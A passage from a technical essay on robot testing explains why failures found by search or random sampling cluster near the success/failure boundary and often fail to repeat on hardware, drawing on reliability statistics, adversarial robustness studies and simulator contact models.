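The proof applies to the optimum, which a search may not reach before it runs out of time. If a program draws failing misalignments at random between 3 and 10 mm and keeps the one closest to normal, then after n failures the one it has kept lies on average 7/(n + 1) mm past the boundary. That is 1 mm after six failures and 0.1 mm after 69. The probability that the failure happens again on the robot is 98% at 1 mm and 58% at 0.1 mm, so more computing time produces failures that are less likely to repeat.

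Koren and Kochenderfer plot the most likely failure found so far as training proceeds, so one could in principle measure the effect by replaying failures from different points on such a curve. However, a less likely failure is not always deeper in the failure region, because it may lie just past a more remote part of the boundary, for example at an unusual tilt rather than a larger misalignment. An engineer who logs the whole search can measure how far the earlier failures are from the boundary and replay one of the deeper ones.

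### Attacks on a humanoid and on a screw detector

Robot researchers also use objectives that keep an attack small, though "small" can mean different things. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against walking and whole-body control policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. At each time step, the attacker decides whether to interfere. If it does, it can distort the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, commanded joint positions and motor torques, all within fixed limits.

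The attacker receives a fixed penalty for every time step in which it interferes. It learned not to interfere on flat ground and to interfere when the robot was about to climb stairs. A policy trained with random perturbations succeeded in 94.4% of runs when the perturbations were random, but in none when the attacker chose them from the same range.

This objective favours attacks with few steps, so removing one step from an efficient attack may be enough to keep the robot upright. It does not favour weak perturbations, because it treats the largest allowed distortion the same as a slight one. It also rewards the attacker for tilting and spinning the robot, and so favours severe failures. The resulting attacks can therefore be close to the boundary in number of steps but far from it in strength.

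Retraining against the attacker raised the real robot's success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes, with 20 trials per terrain. The attacker had found weaknesses worth fixing, but the trials used ordinary terrain without the attacker, so they don't measure how often a particular attack would repeat on hardware.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) limit the size of the perturbation directly in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*. They tested image recognition software that finds screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Their program, PROBE, adds a spot of colour to a camera image, and seven numbers set the spot's position, radius, edge softness and colour. The search minimizes the software's confidence, its accuracy in locating the screw, and the size of the perturbation. That size is the fraction of the image affected multiplied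 by the strength of the colour change.

No single spot is best on all three objectives, so PROBE returns a Pareto set, in which improving a spot on one objective makes it worse on another. Isaku and colleagues tested three detectors, and only 10% to 26% of the returned spots made the detector fail, depending on the detector. The rest were too weak, as expected in a set that ranges from barely visible spots to strong ones. Random search with the same number of trials produced failures in 1.5% to 9.9% of cases.

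For the detector that failed most often, the spots that caused failures averaged 0.0112 in size, compared with 0.0152 for random search. Not all of them lie at the boundary, because the set can also include larger spots that lower the confidence further. An engineer looking for the boundary would take the smallest spot that causes a failure for each image.

Isaku and colleagues also applied spots made for one detector to the others, using 25 new images. Spots made for the most vulnerable detector made it fail in 42.9% of cases, compared with 16.6% for the second detector and 0.8% for the third. Changing the detector moves the failure boundary, much as simulator bias does, though the third detector was also more robust. The experiment used only images, so it provides no evidence about contact or friction.

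### Sampling the boundary on purpose

Some search programs are designed to locate the boundary. For the plug, a program can do this by repeatedly halving the interval between a known success and a known failure. Starting with a success at 0 mm and a failure at 10 mm, it tries 5 mm, which fails, then 2.5 mm, which succeeds, then 3.75 mm, and so on. After seven runs, it has narrowed the boundary to between 2.97 and 3.05 mm. The last failure it found recurs in about 54% of reruns, even though the search worked as intended.

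When there are more conditions, engineers replace the halving with a statistical model that predicts the outcome of scenarios not yet simulated. DNV uses a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and runs the next test where the result is likely to be most informative. This is often near the predicted boundary, since another run deep inside a clearly safe or unsafe area would add little information. Kim also samples the transition between success and failure to map it.

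Such a program finds failures near the boundary, which do not represent failures in general. DNV uses the boundary only as a first step, then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling from a wider area around the likely failures, mixed with some scenarios from normal operation. An engineer could search those samples for failures farther inside the failure region to replay.

### The case for looking at the edge

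Failures are often easy to find but may be uninformative. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the robot car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driving policy could avoid. A search that accepts any failure can keep returning this case. Maximizing the probability of the failure directs the search to failures that the system is more likely to encounter in use.

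*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* similarly argues for small deviations because they are more likely in operation than arbitrarily large ones. The size of the smallest deviation that causes a failure is also a useful measure. If a new version of the plug policy first fails at 4 mm instead of 3 mm, it tolerates more misalignment. Finding a failure at 7 mm in both versions would not show this difference.

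Koren and colleagues add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other individual failure. It does not bound their total probability, because a broad region of slightly less likely scenarios can contribute far more to the failure rate than the single most likely one. A search stuck at a local optimum gives no valid bound.

The most likely failure is also only approximately the first one the robot will encounter in operation. The robot will almost never encounter that exact combination of conditions, but it may well encounter a nearby scenario that also causes failure.

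An engineer who wants to check such a result on hardware should therefore test the predicted boundary. According to the plug search, the tolerance is 3 mm. Several insertions at each of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 mm would show where the real boundary lies.

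## Why rare failures cluster near the boundary even when sampled without bias

An engineer can avoid all of these search objectives by drawing scenarios at random from the conditions expected in use and keeping the failures. If failures are rare, they will still cluster near the boundary. Of the roughly 27 failures in ten thousand random plug insertions, about half have misalignments between 3.0 and 3.2 mm, and on average fewer than one has a misalignment beyond 4 mm.

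### How far past the threshold a random failure lies

The normal density falls faster the further one moves from the mean. If a threshold lies β standard deviations from the mean, the density t standard deviations past it is exp(−βt − t²/2) times the density at the threshold. For small t the first term dominates, so the distance past the threshold roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. For the plug, the density drops by nearly two thirds between 3 mm and 3.3 mm.

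For a flat boundary, *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset) gives the exact mean position of a failure as φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the normal density. Subtracting β gives the mean overshoot, which is 0.37, 0.28 and 0.23 standard deviations for β = 2, 3 and 4. The approximation 1/β is somewhat too high (0.50, 0.33 and 0.25) but improves as failures get rarer.

A single failure at distance d from a flat boundary repeats with probability Φ(d/τ), where τ is the replay error. Averaging this over exponentially distributed overshoots gives

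average repeat probability ≈ 1/2 + exp(a²/2) Φ(−a)

where a is β times the replay error, with the replay error measured in standard deviations of the natural variation. When a is close to zero, the second term is close to one half and nearly every failure repeats. As a grows, the second term shrinks towards zero.

The plug has a β of 3 and a replay error of half a standard deviation, so a is 1.5 and the average repeat probability is 0.71, or 0.69 with the exact overshoots instead of the exponential approximation. If the engineer replayed all 27 random failures, about 19 would fail again and 8 would succeed. An optimizer that stopped at the boundary would find failures that repeat only 50% of the time. More than half of that drop from 100% already occurs with random sampling.

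The table gives exact figures for one condition with a threshold on one side.

| β | Failure probability | Mean overshoot | Repeat probability, replay error 0.1 | Repeat probability, replay error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 92% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.28 | 89% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.23 | 87% | 66% |

Making failures about 700 times rarer lowers the share that repeat when replayed by only five to seven percentage points. The size of the replay error matters much more.

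### A limit for failure regions of any shape

These figures assume a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the result on depth to failure regions of any shape, with any number of conditions, as long as the conditions are independent and normally distributed. By this theorem, if a set of scenarios has probability Φ(b), adding every scenario within r standard deviations of it gives a set with probability at least Φ(b + r), and exactly Φ(b + r) when the boundary is flat.

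To apply the theorem, let the set be all the scenarios in which the robot succeeds. If failures have total probability Φ(−β), successes have probability Φ(β), and the scenarios within r of some success have probability at least Φ(β + r). A failure deeper than r is, by definition, not within r of any success. Such failures therefore have total probability at most Φ(−β − r), so

share of failures deeper than r ≤ Φ(−β − r) / Φ(−β).

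At β = 3 and r = 1, the limit is 2.3%. The plug can fail on either side, which doubles its failure probability to 0.27% and corresponds to β = 2.78. This raises the limit to 2.9%, but the true share of failures more than 1 mm deep is 2.3%.

Adding up the limit over all depths also bounds the mean depth. If conditions are normally distributed, a failure region with a probability of 0.13% has a mean depth of at most 0.28 standard deviations, the value for a flat boundary. A rare failure can therefore fill a broad region only if the conditions are not normally distributed or their natural variation is large compared with the replay error.

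Common failures can lie farther from the boundary than rare ones. For a policy that fails 30% of the time, β is only 0.52, so up to 21% of failures can be more than one standard deviation deep, and the mean depth can reach 0.64 standard deviations. But the same 30% could also consist of many thin strips, in which every failure is shallow.

Shallow failures can still repeat reliably. Suppose a walking robot receives 100 independent random pushes and falls if their combined size, the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 12.2 standard deviations. It falls about 0.13% of the time, and those falls exceed the threshold by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average. If the engineer replays a fall with an error of 0.5 standard deviations in every push, the errors usually increase the combined size, so about 99% of the falls repeat. The set of successes is a ball, which is convex, and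 failures are more likely to repeat when the set of successes is convex, as the section on boundary distance explained.

### Near the boundary but far from the design point

When conditions are independent and normally distributed, the most likely failure is also the one closest to the mean in standard deviations. Structural engineers call it the design point. Broccardo and Royset point out that it describes the boundary of the failure region and not its interior. It is where a system is most likely to cross into failure, but not the state in which one should expect to find a failed system.

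With many conditions, the design point can be very far from a typical failure. Suppose the walking robot instead receives 100 pushes, counted as positive to the left and negative to the right, and falls when they add up to more than 30 times the standard deviation of a single push. The sum's standard deviation is 10 times that of a single push, so β is 3. At the design point, every push is 0.3 standard deviations to the left. In a typical fall, the pushes vary in direction and have ordinary sizes of around one standard deviation, but they average 0.33 standard deviations to the left.

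This typical fall is about 10 standard deviations from the design point, because the pushes still vary freely in the 99 directions that do not affect their sum. A random fall has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of lying within 5 standard deviations of the design point. Yet the typical fall is only 0.28 standard deviations from the boundary, as the overshoot law predicts for one condition, and shifting every push about 0.03 standard deviations to the right would keep the robot upright.

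Chiron (2023) describes how, with d independent normal conditions, nearly all the probability lies in a narrow ring about √d from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but the volume close to it is so small that random scenarios almost never fall there. For 100 conditions, the ring has a radius of 10, far outside a design point at a distance of 3.

An engineer who replays the design point tests a gentle, steady push that the robot will hardly ever encounter. To see a typical failure, she should replay one drawn at random from the failures.

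### The debate over the design point

Structural engineers disagree about how informative the design point is. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, challenged its significance for strongly nonlinear problems. The standard approximation, FORM, replaces the real boundary with a flat one that touches it at the design point. Chiron notes that this can be accurate near the design point but wrong in the ring, where most failures occur. Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025), in *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures*, also consider the design point less relevant when there are many conditions.

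Karl Breitung, who helped develop the mathematics behind these approximations, argues in *Failure Probability Estimation, a Short History* that newer sampling methods all end up drawing scenarios near the design points, so engineers might as well start there. *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) calls one of these methods a disguised form of importance sampling around design points. Its acknowledgements also mention a confirmed error in Katafygiotis and Zuev's paper. The distance of 10 in the example above does not depend on that paper, since it follows from adding up 99 independent squared normal variables.

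Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides consider different limits. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, relies on a theorem about failures that become ever rarer while the number of conditions, d, stays fixed. As β grows, the sideways scatter of failures around the design point stays near √(d − 1), so it becomes small relative to β. With three conditions and a β of 3, the scatter is about 1.4, and the design point represents typical failures fairly well. With 100 conditions, β would have to be well above 10, which means a failure probability below 10⁻²³. No one tests robots for failures that rare, so the critics are right about where failures lie for long sequences of disturbances. Breitung accepts that finding design points is not enough when there are many conditions.

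FORM can still give a good failure probability. If the boundary is flat, Φ(−β) is exact with any number of conditions, even though almost no failures lie near the design point. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* finds that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many conditions, but gives no measure of its own accuracy. An engineer can check the accuracy by drawing failures at random and measuring their distance to the boundary.

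The limit on depth applies to every failure region under normally distributed conditions, whether its failures gather around one design point or spread across the ring, so neither side's argument changes it.

### When natural variation is large

The limit gives depth in standard deviations of the natural variation, which must be converted to millimetres to compare it with a laboratory's replay error. Suppose a robot picks up parts whose positions vary with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and it fails when a part is more than 30 mm off to one side. The failure probability is 0.13%, the same as for the plug on one side. But the mean overshoot is now 2.8 mm, so with a replay error of 0.5 mm, about 94% of the failures repeat.

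Rare failures therefore repeat reliably when the replay error is much smaller than the natural standard deviation divided by β. For the plug, that quotient is 0.33 mm. Reducing the replay error from 0.5 mm to 0.05 mm would raise the average repeat probability from 69% to 94%.

An engineer replaying a failure cannot set every condition. If the failure occurs only at unusually low friction and the engineer cannot control friction, each replay draws a new value from the natural distribution. The formula above then does not apply, because the replays no longer centre on the scenario that failed. If friction that low occurs once in 370 draws and the failure depends on nothing else, it will repeat about once in 370 replays.

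### When the conditions are not normal

Heavier tails produce failures farther past the boundary. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructs a condition whose distribution is normal up to 3.5 and Pareto beyond it, so its tail probability falls as a power of the value. With his numbers, the power is about 6.7 and the mean overshoot past 3.5 is 0.62, compared with 0.25 for a normal tail.

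Engineers often transform such conditions into normally distributed ones, and the isoperimetric limit holds after the transformation. But the transformation changes distances. In Breitung's example, the step from 3.5 to 4.5 on the normal scale corresponds to a step from 3.5 to about 6.6 on the original one. An error of half a millimetre in the laboratory stays the same size, so it covers a much smaller part of that step. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, adds that for the same reason the design point on the normal scale may not be the most likely failure under the original distribution.

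A second peak in the distribution has a larger effect. The worn fixture from the previous section, which shifts 2% of the plugs by about 5 mm, would cause 88% of all failures, and nearly all of them would repeat. These failures would still be fairly rare, at one attempt in 50.

Discrete conditions can remove the connection between rarity and depth. If 1% of plugs have the new type of connector from the previous section, the resulting failures are rare but not shallow. A discrete outcome causes no such problem. Vořechovský's method estimates failure probabilities from runs that report only success or failure, as long as the conditions vary continuously. The isoperimetric limit also requires only the set of failures, not a score.

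### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Small errors in the assumed distribution can matter a lot because rare failures depend on its tails, where engineers have the least data. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) study the highest possible failure probability when the true distribution is within a Wasserstein distance δ of the assumed normal one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance the attempts must move to turn one distribution into the other.

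If the nearest failure is at a distance r from the mean, they prove that this worst-case probability eventually falls no faster than δ²/r² as r grows, while the normal tail falls much faster. If the plug tolerated 4 mm instead of 3 mm, it would fail in 0.006% of attempts under the assumed distribution, but in at least 0.06% in the worst case, even with δ at only 0.1 mm.

In that worst case, the additional failures lie right at the boundary, because moving attempts further would use up more of the allowed distance. But the true distribution could also produce failures well past the boundary. If the gripper slips in one attempt out of 3,600 and leaves the plug 6 mm off, the Wasserstein distance is still only about 0.1 mm. These slips would each be 2 mm past the boundary and would account for about four fifths of all failures. An engineer would need to observe thousands of grasps to notice them.

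The overshoot law is therefore more reliable for failures that arise when ordinary variation happens to be large than for failures with a separate cause, such as a slipped grasp or a worn fixture. Before relying on it, an engineer could check whether the failures she found by random sampling share an unusual cause.

### What rare-event samplers return

Importance sampling favours risky scenarios and then reweights the results. Beck and Zuev (2015) show in *Rare Event Simulation* that the best distribution to draw from is the natural distribution restricted to failures. Every draw would then be a failure with the same weight, and a single draw would give the exact failure probability. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because calculating it requires knowing the failure probability, but many samplers are designed to approximate it. Its failures follow the same distribution as those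 found by random testing, so an ideal sampler would find failures faster, but they would be no farther from the boundary on average.

Ahn and colleagues' sampler follows the overshoot law almost exactly. To draw the condition that drives the failure, it takes the threshold and adds an exponential random number divided by the threshold. It draws the other conditions from their ordinary normal distributions. For the plug on one side, this gives 3 mm plus an overshoot averaging 0.33 mm.

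Cross-entropy methods start with an adjustable distribution, such as one or more bell curves. The program draws scenarios, gives more weight to those closest to failure, refits the distribution to them, and repeats with a stricter threshold each time until it is sampling the failure region. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes two common difficulties. When scenarios have many conditions, samples from the bell curves concentrate in a thin shell and the calculation becomes unstable. If there are several separate failure regions, the program needs enough curves to cover them, and the engineer may not know how many that is.

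A single bell curve fitted to the plug's failures on both sides has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.3 mm, so nearly two thirds of its draws succeed. Two narrow curves centred near −3.28 and 3.28 mm fit much better. Gao and Karniadakis start with 20 curves and let the program remove unnecessary ones. They also mix in a distribution with a heavier tail to explore more remote scenarios.

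Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. It draws ordinary scenarios and keeps the tenth or so that score closest to failure, which sets a threshold. It then generates new scenarios around them that also meet the threshold, and repeats. For the plug, the successive thresholds would be about 1.6, 2.6 and 3 mm. When this works, the last set of scenarios approximates a random sample of failures.

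A search program can also settle in the wrong region. Breitung's 2017 paper gives an example with two conditions, in which the system fails if the first exceeds 4 standard deviations or the second exceeds 5. The score at first improves much faster along the second condition, so the program moves in that direction and misses the failures along the first. The failures in the region it reaches are close to a boundary, but they make up less than 1% of the total failure probability.

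Other samplers are designed to find failures farther from the boundary. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, test controllers such as a cruise control that must brake behind another car. Their program first explores scenarios near the predicted boundary, then encloses the likely failures in a region with flat sides. It draws some scenarios uniformly from this region and the rest from the natural distribution. Uniform sampling draws equally often from deep and shallow parts of the failure region that have the same volume, so the unweighted list overstates how far failures usually lie from the boundary.

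For the plug, nearly all failures drawn evenly between 3 and 10 mm would repeat. The weights correct for the excess of deep failures when the engineer estimates a probability, because a failure at 3.1 mm counts about 2,200 times as much as one at 5 mm. She can also use the weights to choose which failures to replay. If she picks from the list with probabilities proportional to the weights, she gets approximately the failures that random testing would have produced, and they repeat about 69% of the time.

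## How contact turns small errors in pose, friction and timing into a different outcome

A failure near the boundary is unreliable on replay only if the real setup deviates from its specification by about as much as the failure's distance from the boundary, and if an error that large changes the outcome. Small errors often change the outcome when objects touch, because contact switches between distinct states. For example, a surface either sticks or slides, and a plug either enters its opening or rests on the rim.

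### Friction and the slip threshold

Place a block of mass m on a surface tilted by an angle θ. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of mg sin θ and presses it against the surface with mg cos θ. By Coulomb's law, friction can resist a pull of up to μ times the pressing force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The block slides when mg sin θ is greater than μmg cos θ, which simplifies to

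tan θ > μ.

The block starts to slide at a slope of 16.7° if the friction coefficient μ is 0.30, and at 17.7° if it is 0.32. On a 17.2° slope, it stays put at 0.32 but slides 18 cm in the first two seconds at 0.30, assuming friction is the same for a moving block as for a resting one. Gripping has a similar threshold. If two fingers each press on a half-kilogram object with 8 N, they drop it at 0.30 and hold it at 0.32.

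Real surfaces vary by more than this. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, had a robot slide a steel block over four materials and mapped friction across an area of about 20 by 40 cm. Within one sheet, the coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.016 for Delrin (a hard plastic), 0.017 for ABS plastic, 0.024 for plywood and 0.064 for polyurethane. Sliding also polished the surfaces, and after 100 passes the coefficient fell from 0.16 to 0.12 on Delrin and from 0.28 to 0.24 on plywood.

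An engineer can avoid most of the variation across a sheet by putting the block on the same spot each time. Wear is harder to avoid, and it always lowers the friction, so it acts like simulator bias until she measures the friction again. On the plywood, wear would have moved the critical angle from 15.6° to 13.5°.

Small differences in friction add up over a movement. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) analysed 2,000 pushes of a block on each of four materials. Every push was 150 mm long and identical relative to the block's starting pose, yet the block's final position varied with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 mm along one axis and 3 to 11 mm along the other. The standard deviation of its rotation was 1.3° to 4.7°.

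Much of this scatter arose because the robot dragged the block back after each push without restoring its orientation, and friction depended on the direction of sliding. Once Ma and Rodriguez took the starting orientation into account, the larger spread on polyurethane fell from 11.4 to 1.6 mm. On ABS it fell only from 5.3 to 3.2 mm, probably because of wear. A laboratory that controls orientation can therefore remove part of its replay error, but how much depends on the material.

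How much the outcome varies also depends on the action. *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017) repeated each of more than 300 different pushes 100 times, and the spread was between 10% and 40% of the movement. Some pushes brought the block to nearly the same place every time, while others scattered it or sent it to one of several separate places, even though any differences between the repeats at the start were too small for the sensors to detect.

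### Landing on one side of an edge

Many sockets have a sloped lead-in around the opening. A plug pressed down on a slope of angle α slides inwards if tan α > μ, the same condition as for the block, and a 45° slope satisfies it for most materials. The flat rim outside the lead-in pushes straight up, so pressing harder there doesn't move the plug sideways. In the plug example, the slope would end at 3 mm. A plug that lands on the slope slides in and meets the socket walls. The policy then receives different forces and positions than it would with the plug on the rim, so its later actions also differ.

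A small error in position can also make a robot fail to grasp a handle. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) presents AnyMug, a policy that picks up mugs by the handle and has to place one finger on each side of it before closing. If the handle is slightly out of place, a finger can land on top of it and tip the mug, or both fingers can end up on the same side and close on nothing. *AnyPos* (2025) reports a similar failure on a real two-armed robot, in which the gripper missed a fork because the fork lay slightly out of place after a reset.

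A plug resting on the rim can also look like a success. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated peg insertions, varying the pose by 5 mm and 5° and the friction coefficient from 0.15 to 0.9. Of 500 runs that passed a check based on the robot's joint movements, 159 had failed because the peg was not seated. A detector that used camera images caught 94% of these false successes. An engineer who relied on the joint-movement check when replaying a failure could wrongly conclude that the failure had gone away.

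### Timing and balance

A simple model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum with all its mass at a constant height h above the ground. If the mass is a distance x ahead of the point where the feet push on the ground, gravity accelerates it further forwards at (g/h)x. Let ω = √(g/h), and let v be the speed of the mass. The combined deviation x + v/ω changes at a rate of v + ωx. This rate is ω times the deviation, so the deviation grows as exp(ωt).

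For a centre of mass at 0.9 m, ω is 3.3 per second, so a deviation grows about 5-fold in half a second and 27-fold in one second. The robot can recover without stepping only while the deviation is within the length of its foot, because it cannot move its centre of pressure past its toes. Suppose the foot reaches 10 cm ahead of the ankle and a push leaves a deviation of 3 cm. The robot then has 0.36 seconds to react. If it reacts after 0.33 seconds, it stays up, but if it reacts after 0.40 seconds, it has to take a step or fall.

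Part of the delay varies because the policy acts at fixed intervals. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its policy ten times a second on a real arm, so up to 100 ms can pass between a disturbance and the next decision. AnyMug selects an action twelve times a second, and its camera takes 30 images a second, which can add another 33 ms. Motors also respond late. For this reason, *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) used torques measured at the motors instead of the commanded ones when comparing real and simulated jumps by the two-legged robot Cassie.

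The pendulum's deviation grows by 39% in 100 ms. A policy that acts 50 times a second leaves 20 ms of uncertainty in timing, and the deviation grows by 7% in that time. The robot in the example can recover from an initial deviation of up to 7.2 cm if its reaction time is 100 ms, and up to 6.7 cm if it is 120 ms. A simulator can apply a push at the same point in the control cycle in every run, which is hard to do on hardware.

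### Converting setup errors into boundary distances

The size of the replay error depends heavily on the equipment. Yu and colleagues' robot positioned its pusher to within 0.1 mm, and their motion-tracking cameras located the block to within 0.5 mm and 0.5°. AnyMug uses an ordinary colour camera, and its pose estimates had standard deviations of 2.6 to 2.8 mm in each direction and 0.06 to 0.17 radians (4° to 10°) in rotation. The rotation error can matter more than the position error, because a rotation error of 0.1 radians shifts a handle that is 5 cm from the mug's axis by 5 mm.

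The plug's rare failures lie on average about 0.3 mm past the boundary. That is three times the error of an accurate industrial robot but about a tenth of the error of the camera estimates. The argument's second premise, that the conditions in a replay differ from the specified ones by a comparable amount, therefore holds only in some laboratories.

Some evaluations do not match individual scenarios. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators placed objects at random within set ranges without recording the positions, and some of the objects wore out during the tests. *SimFoundry* (2026) deliberately matches the range of positions between simulation and reality, but not each position. Such evaluations can reasonably compare average success rates, but they cannot show whether a particular failure repeats.

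Errors in friction and slope can be compared with a failure's distance from the boundary by expressing all three as friction coefficients. Suppose a search finds that a block with a friction coefficient of 0.30 slides off a 17.2° slope. It would stay put at 0.31, so the failure is 0.01 past the boundary. On plywood, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.024. If the engineer sets the slope with a standard deviation of 0.5°, that is equivalent to a friction error of 0.01, and the two errors combine to 0.026. The failure is only 0.37 combined standard deviations past the boundary and repeats about 64% of the time. For it to be two standard deviations past the boundary and repeat 98% of the time, the slope would have to be 19.4°.

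An engineer can also correct the setup before starting the run. The robot in *AI-Driven Robotics for Optics* (2025) places lenses and mirrors on a magnetic table. Uneven magnetic pull and worn gripper pads sometimes shift these parts, so the robot checks each position with a camera and places the part again if it is more than 0.5 mm off. With an accurate camera, the same rule would make a plug failure at 3.5 mm repeat every time instead of 84% of the time, but a failure at 3.1 mm would still repeat only 62% of the time.

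### What feedback, compliance and retries absorb

Many robots correct errors as they go, although all of these examples assume that an error persists. AnyMug updates its estimate of the mug's pose at every decision and adjusts its approach. In simulation, with pose errors of the measured size, it grasped 93% of upright mugs. A planned grasp that made no corrections succeeded in 90%, 82% and 63% of trials with errors of 20, 25 and 30 mm, respectively. Those errors are about ten times larger than those in the AnyMug test, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of feedback. On the real robot, AnyMug succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and the planned grasp in 13 of 20, too few trials to establish a difference.

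Averaging over random errors makes a sharp boundary look gradual, so the gradual decline in the planned grasp's success rate does not prove that its boundary is gradual. If the errors acted in two directions and every grasp failed beyond exactly 43 mm, the success rates would still be about 90%, 77% and 64%. To find out whether the boundary is sharp or gradual, an engineer has to repeat the grasp at fixed offsets.

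Compliance, the ability of the arm or gripper to give way under force, can make the effect of friction gradual. Suppose the robot presses a plug onto a 45° lead-in with a force of 10 N. Balancing the forces on a sliding plug gives a sideways force of 10(1 − μ)/(1 + μ), which is 5.4 N when the friction coefficient μ is 0.30. An arm that gives way by 1 mm for every 2 N lets the plug shift up to 2.7 mm towards the opening, while one that needs 50 N per millimetre lets it shift only 0.1 mm. Raising μ to 0.32, the same change that decides whether the block slides, reduces the compliant arm's maximum shift by only about a tenth of a millimetre, to 2.6 mm.

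Cassie has compliant feet, with rubber pads that help spread a landing over tens of milliseconds. Acosta and colleagues found that the simulated landings hardly depended on the friction coefficient, because the feet mostly did not slip. The coefficient affects the outcome only once the sideways force on a foot reaches the maximum that friction can resist.

Precision may also matter only at a few moments. *AnyPos* used a network to predict a robot's actions from video and replayed them on hardware. Only 57% of the predicted actions counted as accurate, yet the robot completed nearly all the task steps because few actions needed high precision. An error that may have no effect as the arm crosses open space ends the attempt if it happens as the gripper closes on a fork.

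Retries move the boundary between success and failure and make it more gradual. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* counts a run as a failure only if a person has to step in, and records first-try success separately. If each attempt independently fails half the time, three attempts in a row fail 12.5% of the time. If the boundary is set where half of runs fail, allowing three attempts moves it to where a single attempt fails 79% of the time. A policy gains little from repeating the same movement from the same position, so it has to change something between attempts, such as its grip.

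When feedback, compliance or retries make the failure probability rise slowly, a small replay error hardly changes the odds of failure. In these cases, the premise that crossing the boundary changes the outcome is weak.

### Why simulators place the boundary differently

Two simulators can produce different outcomes for the same scenario because they approximate contact differently. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that computing the microscopic forces between surfaces is infeasible for whole robots. Simulators reproduce only the visible effects of these forces: solid objects do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy.

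*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) identifies which physical laws each approximation breaks. One common shortcut replaces the circular limit on friction with a square one. This simplifies the calculation but allows up to √2 times as much friction along the diagonals. With a coefficient of 0.30, the block from the slope example then holds until 23.0° instead of 16.7° if the slope runs along a diagonal. Turning the ramp by 45° would therefore change the simulated result, but not the real one.

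Le Lidec and colleagues describe another approximation in MuJoCo and Drake, which lets a sliding object push on a surface it is not quite touching. The gap is the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With steps of 2 ms, a coefficient of 0.3 and a plug sliding at 10 cm/s, the gap is 0.06 mm, which is small compared with most replay errors. Beker and colleagues note that approximations of this kind can also cause creep, a slow drift of objects that should stay still, which could matter more in a long run.

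The simulators also need different settings to reproduce the same motion. Acosta and colleagues fitted three of them to 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. A tilt test put the real friction coefficient at 0.18, but the best fit was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. By the slip formula, these fitted values give a slope critical angles of 5.7°, 12.4° and 19.8°, while the tilt test implies 10.2°. Using 0.18 instead would correct the angle but make the simulated tosses less accurate, so tuning a simulator to place one boundary correctly can misplace another.

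Even with the fitted values, a simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. All three simulators did badly on certain tosses, often ones in which an edge or corner hit the table. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for computing where two objects touch, in which no method was right in every test. They identify sharp edges as a particular difficulty. The plug's boundary lies at such an edge.

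A fault in how a simulator handles edge contact can create failures that do not exist in reality. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark task in which a robot puts a can in a basket. The physics engine PhysX sometimes calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm at a place where the two were not touching. It then removed this false overlap in a single time step, which threw the can out at several metres per second. They placed the can in 300 poses close to one that had triggered the fault, and it flew out in 91% of them in PhysX. In MuJoCo, another physics engine, it flew out in 5% with default settings and 42% with stiffer contact. After they corrected the threshold that caused the false contact, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 runs on five such tasks, up from 89.

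Failure search could return many of these ejections, but they would not happen on the robot, because the real basket wall does not push on a can that isn't touching it. Simulated reruns with random replay errors would not reveal this, because moving the can slightly would rarely prevent the ejection. Errors in an object's shape can have a similar effect. In *RESET* (2026), a simulated task that was solvable with objects of the correct size could become impossible when they were enlarged.

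How much these differences matter depends partly on the policy. In *SimEX* (2026), robot tools that a coding agent developed in one simulator almost always failed at first in another, though one trial run and one repair improved them sharply. The two simulators also had different object models and graphics, so contact was not the only possible cause. AnyMug, which corrects its movements throughout the grasp, was trained in PhysX and succeeded in 93% to 94% of trials there. Without retraining, it still succeeded in 85% to 90% of trials in a different physics engine.

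## Failures that fill broad regions of conditions

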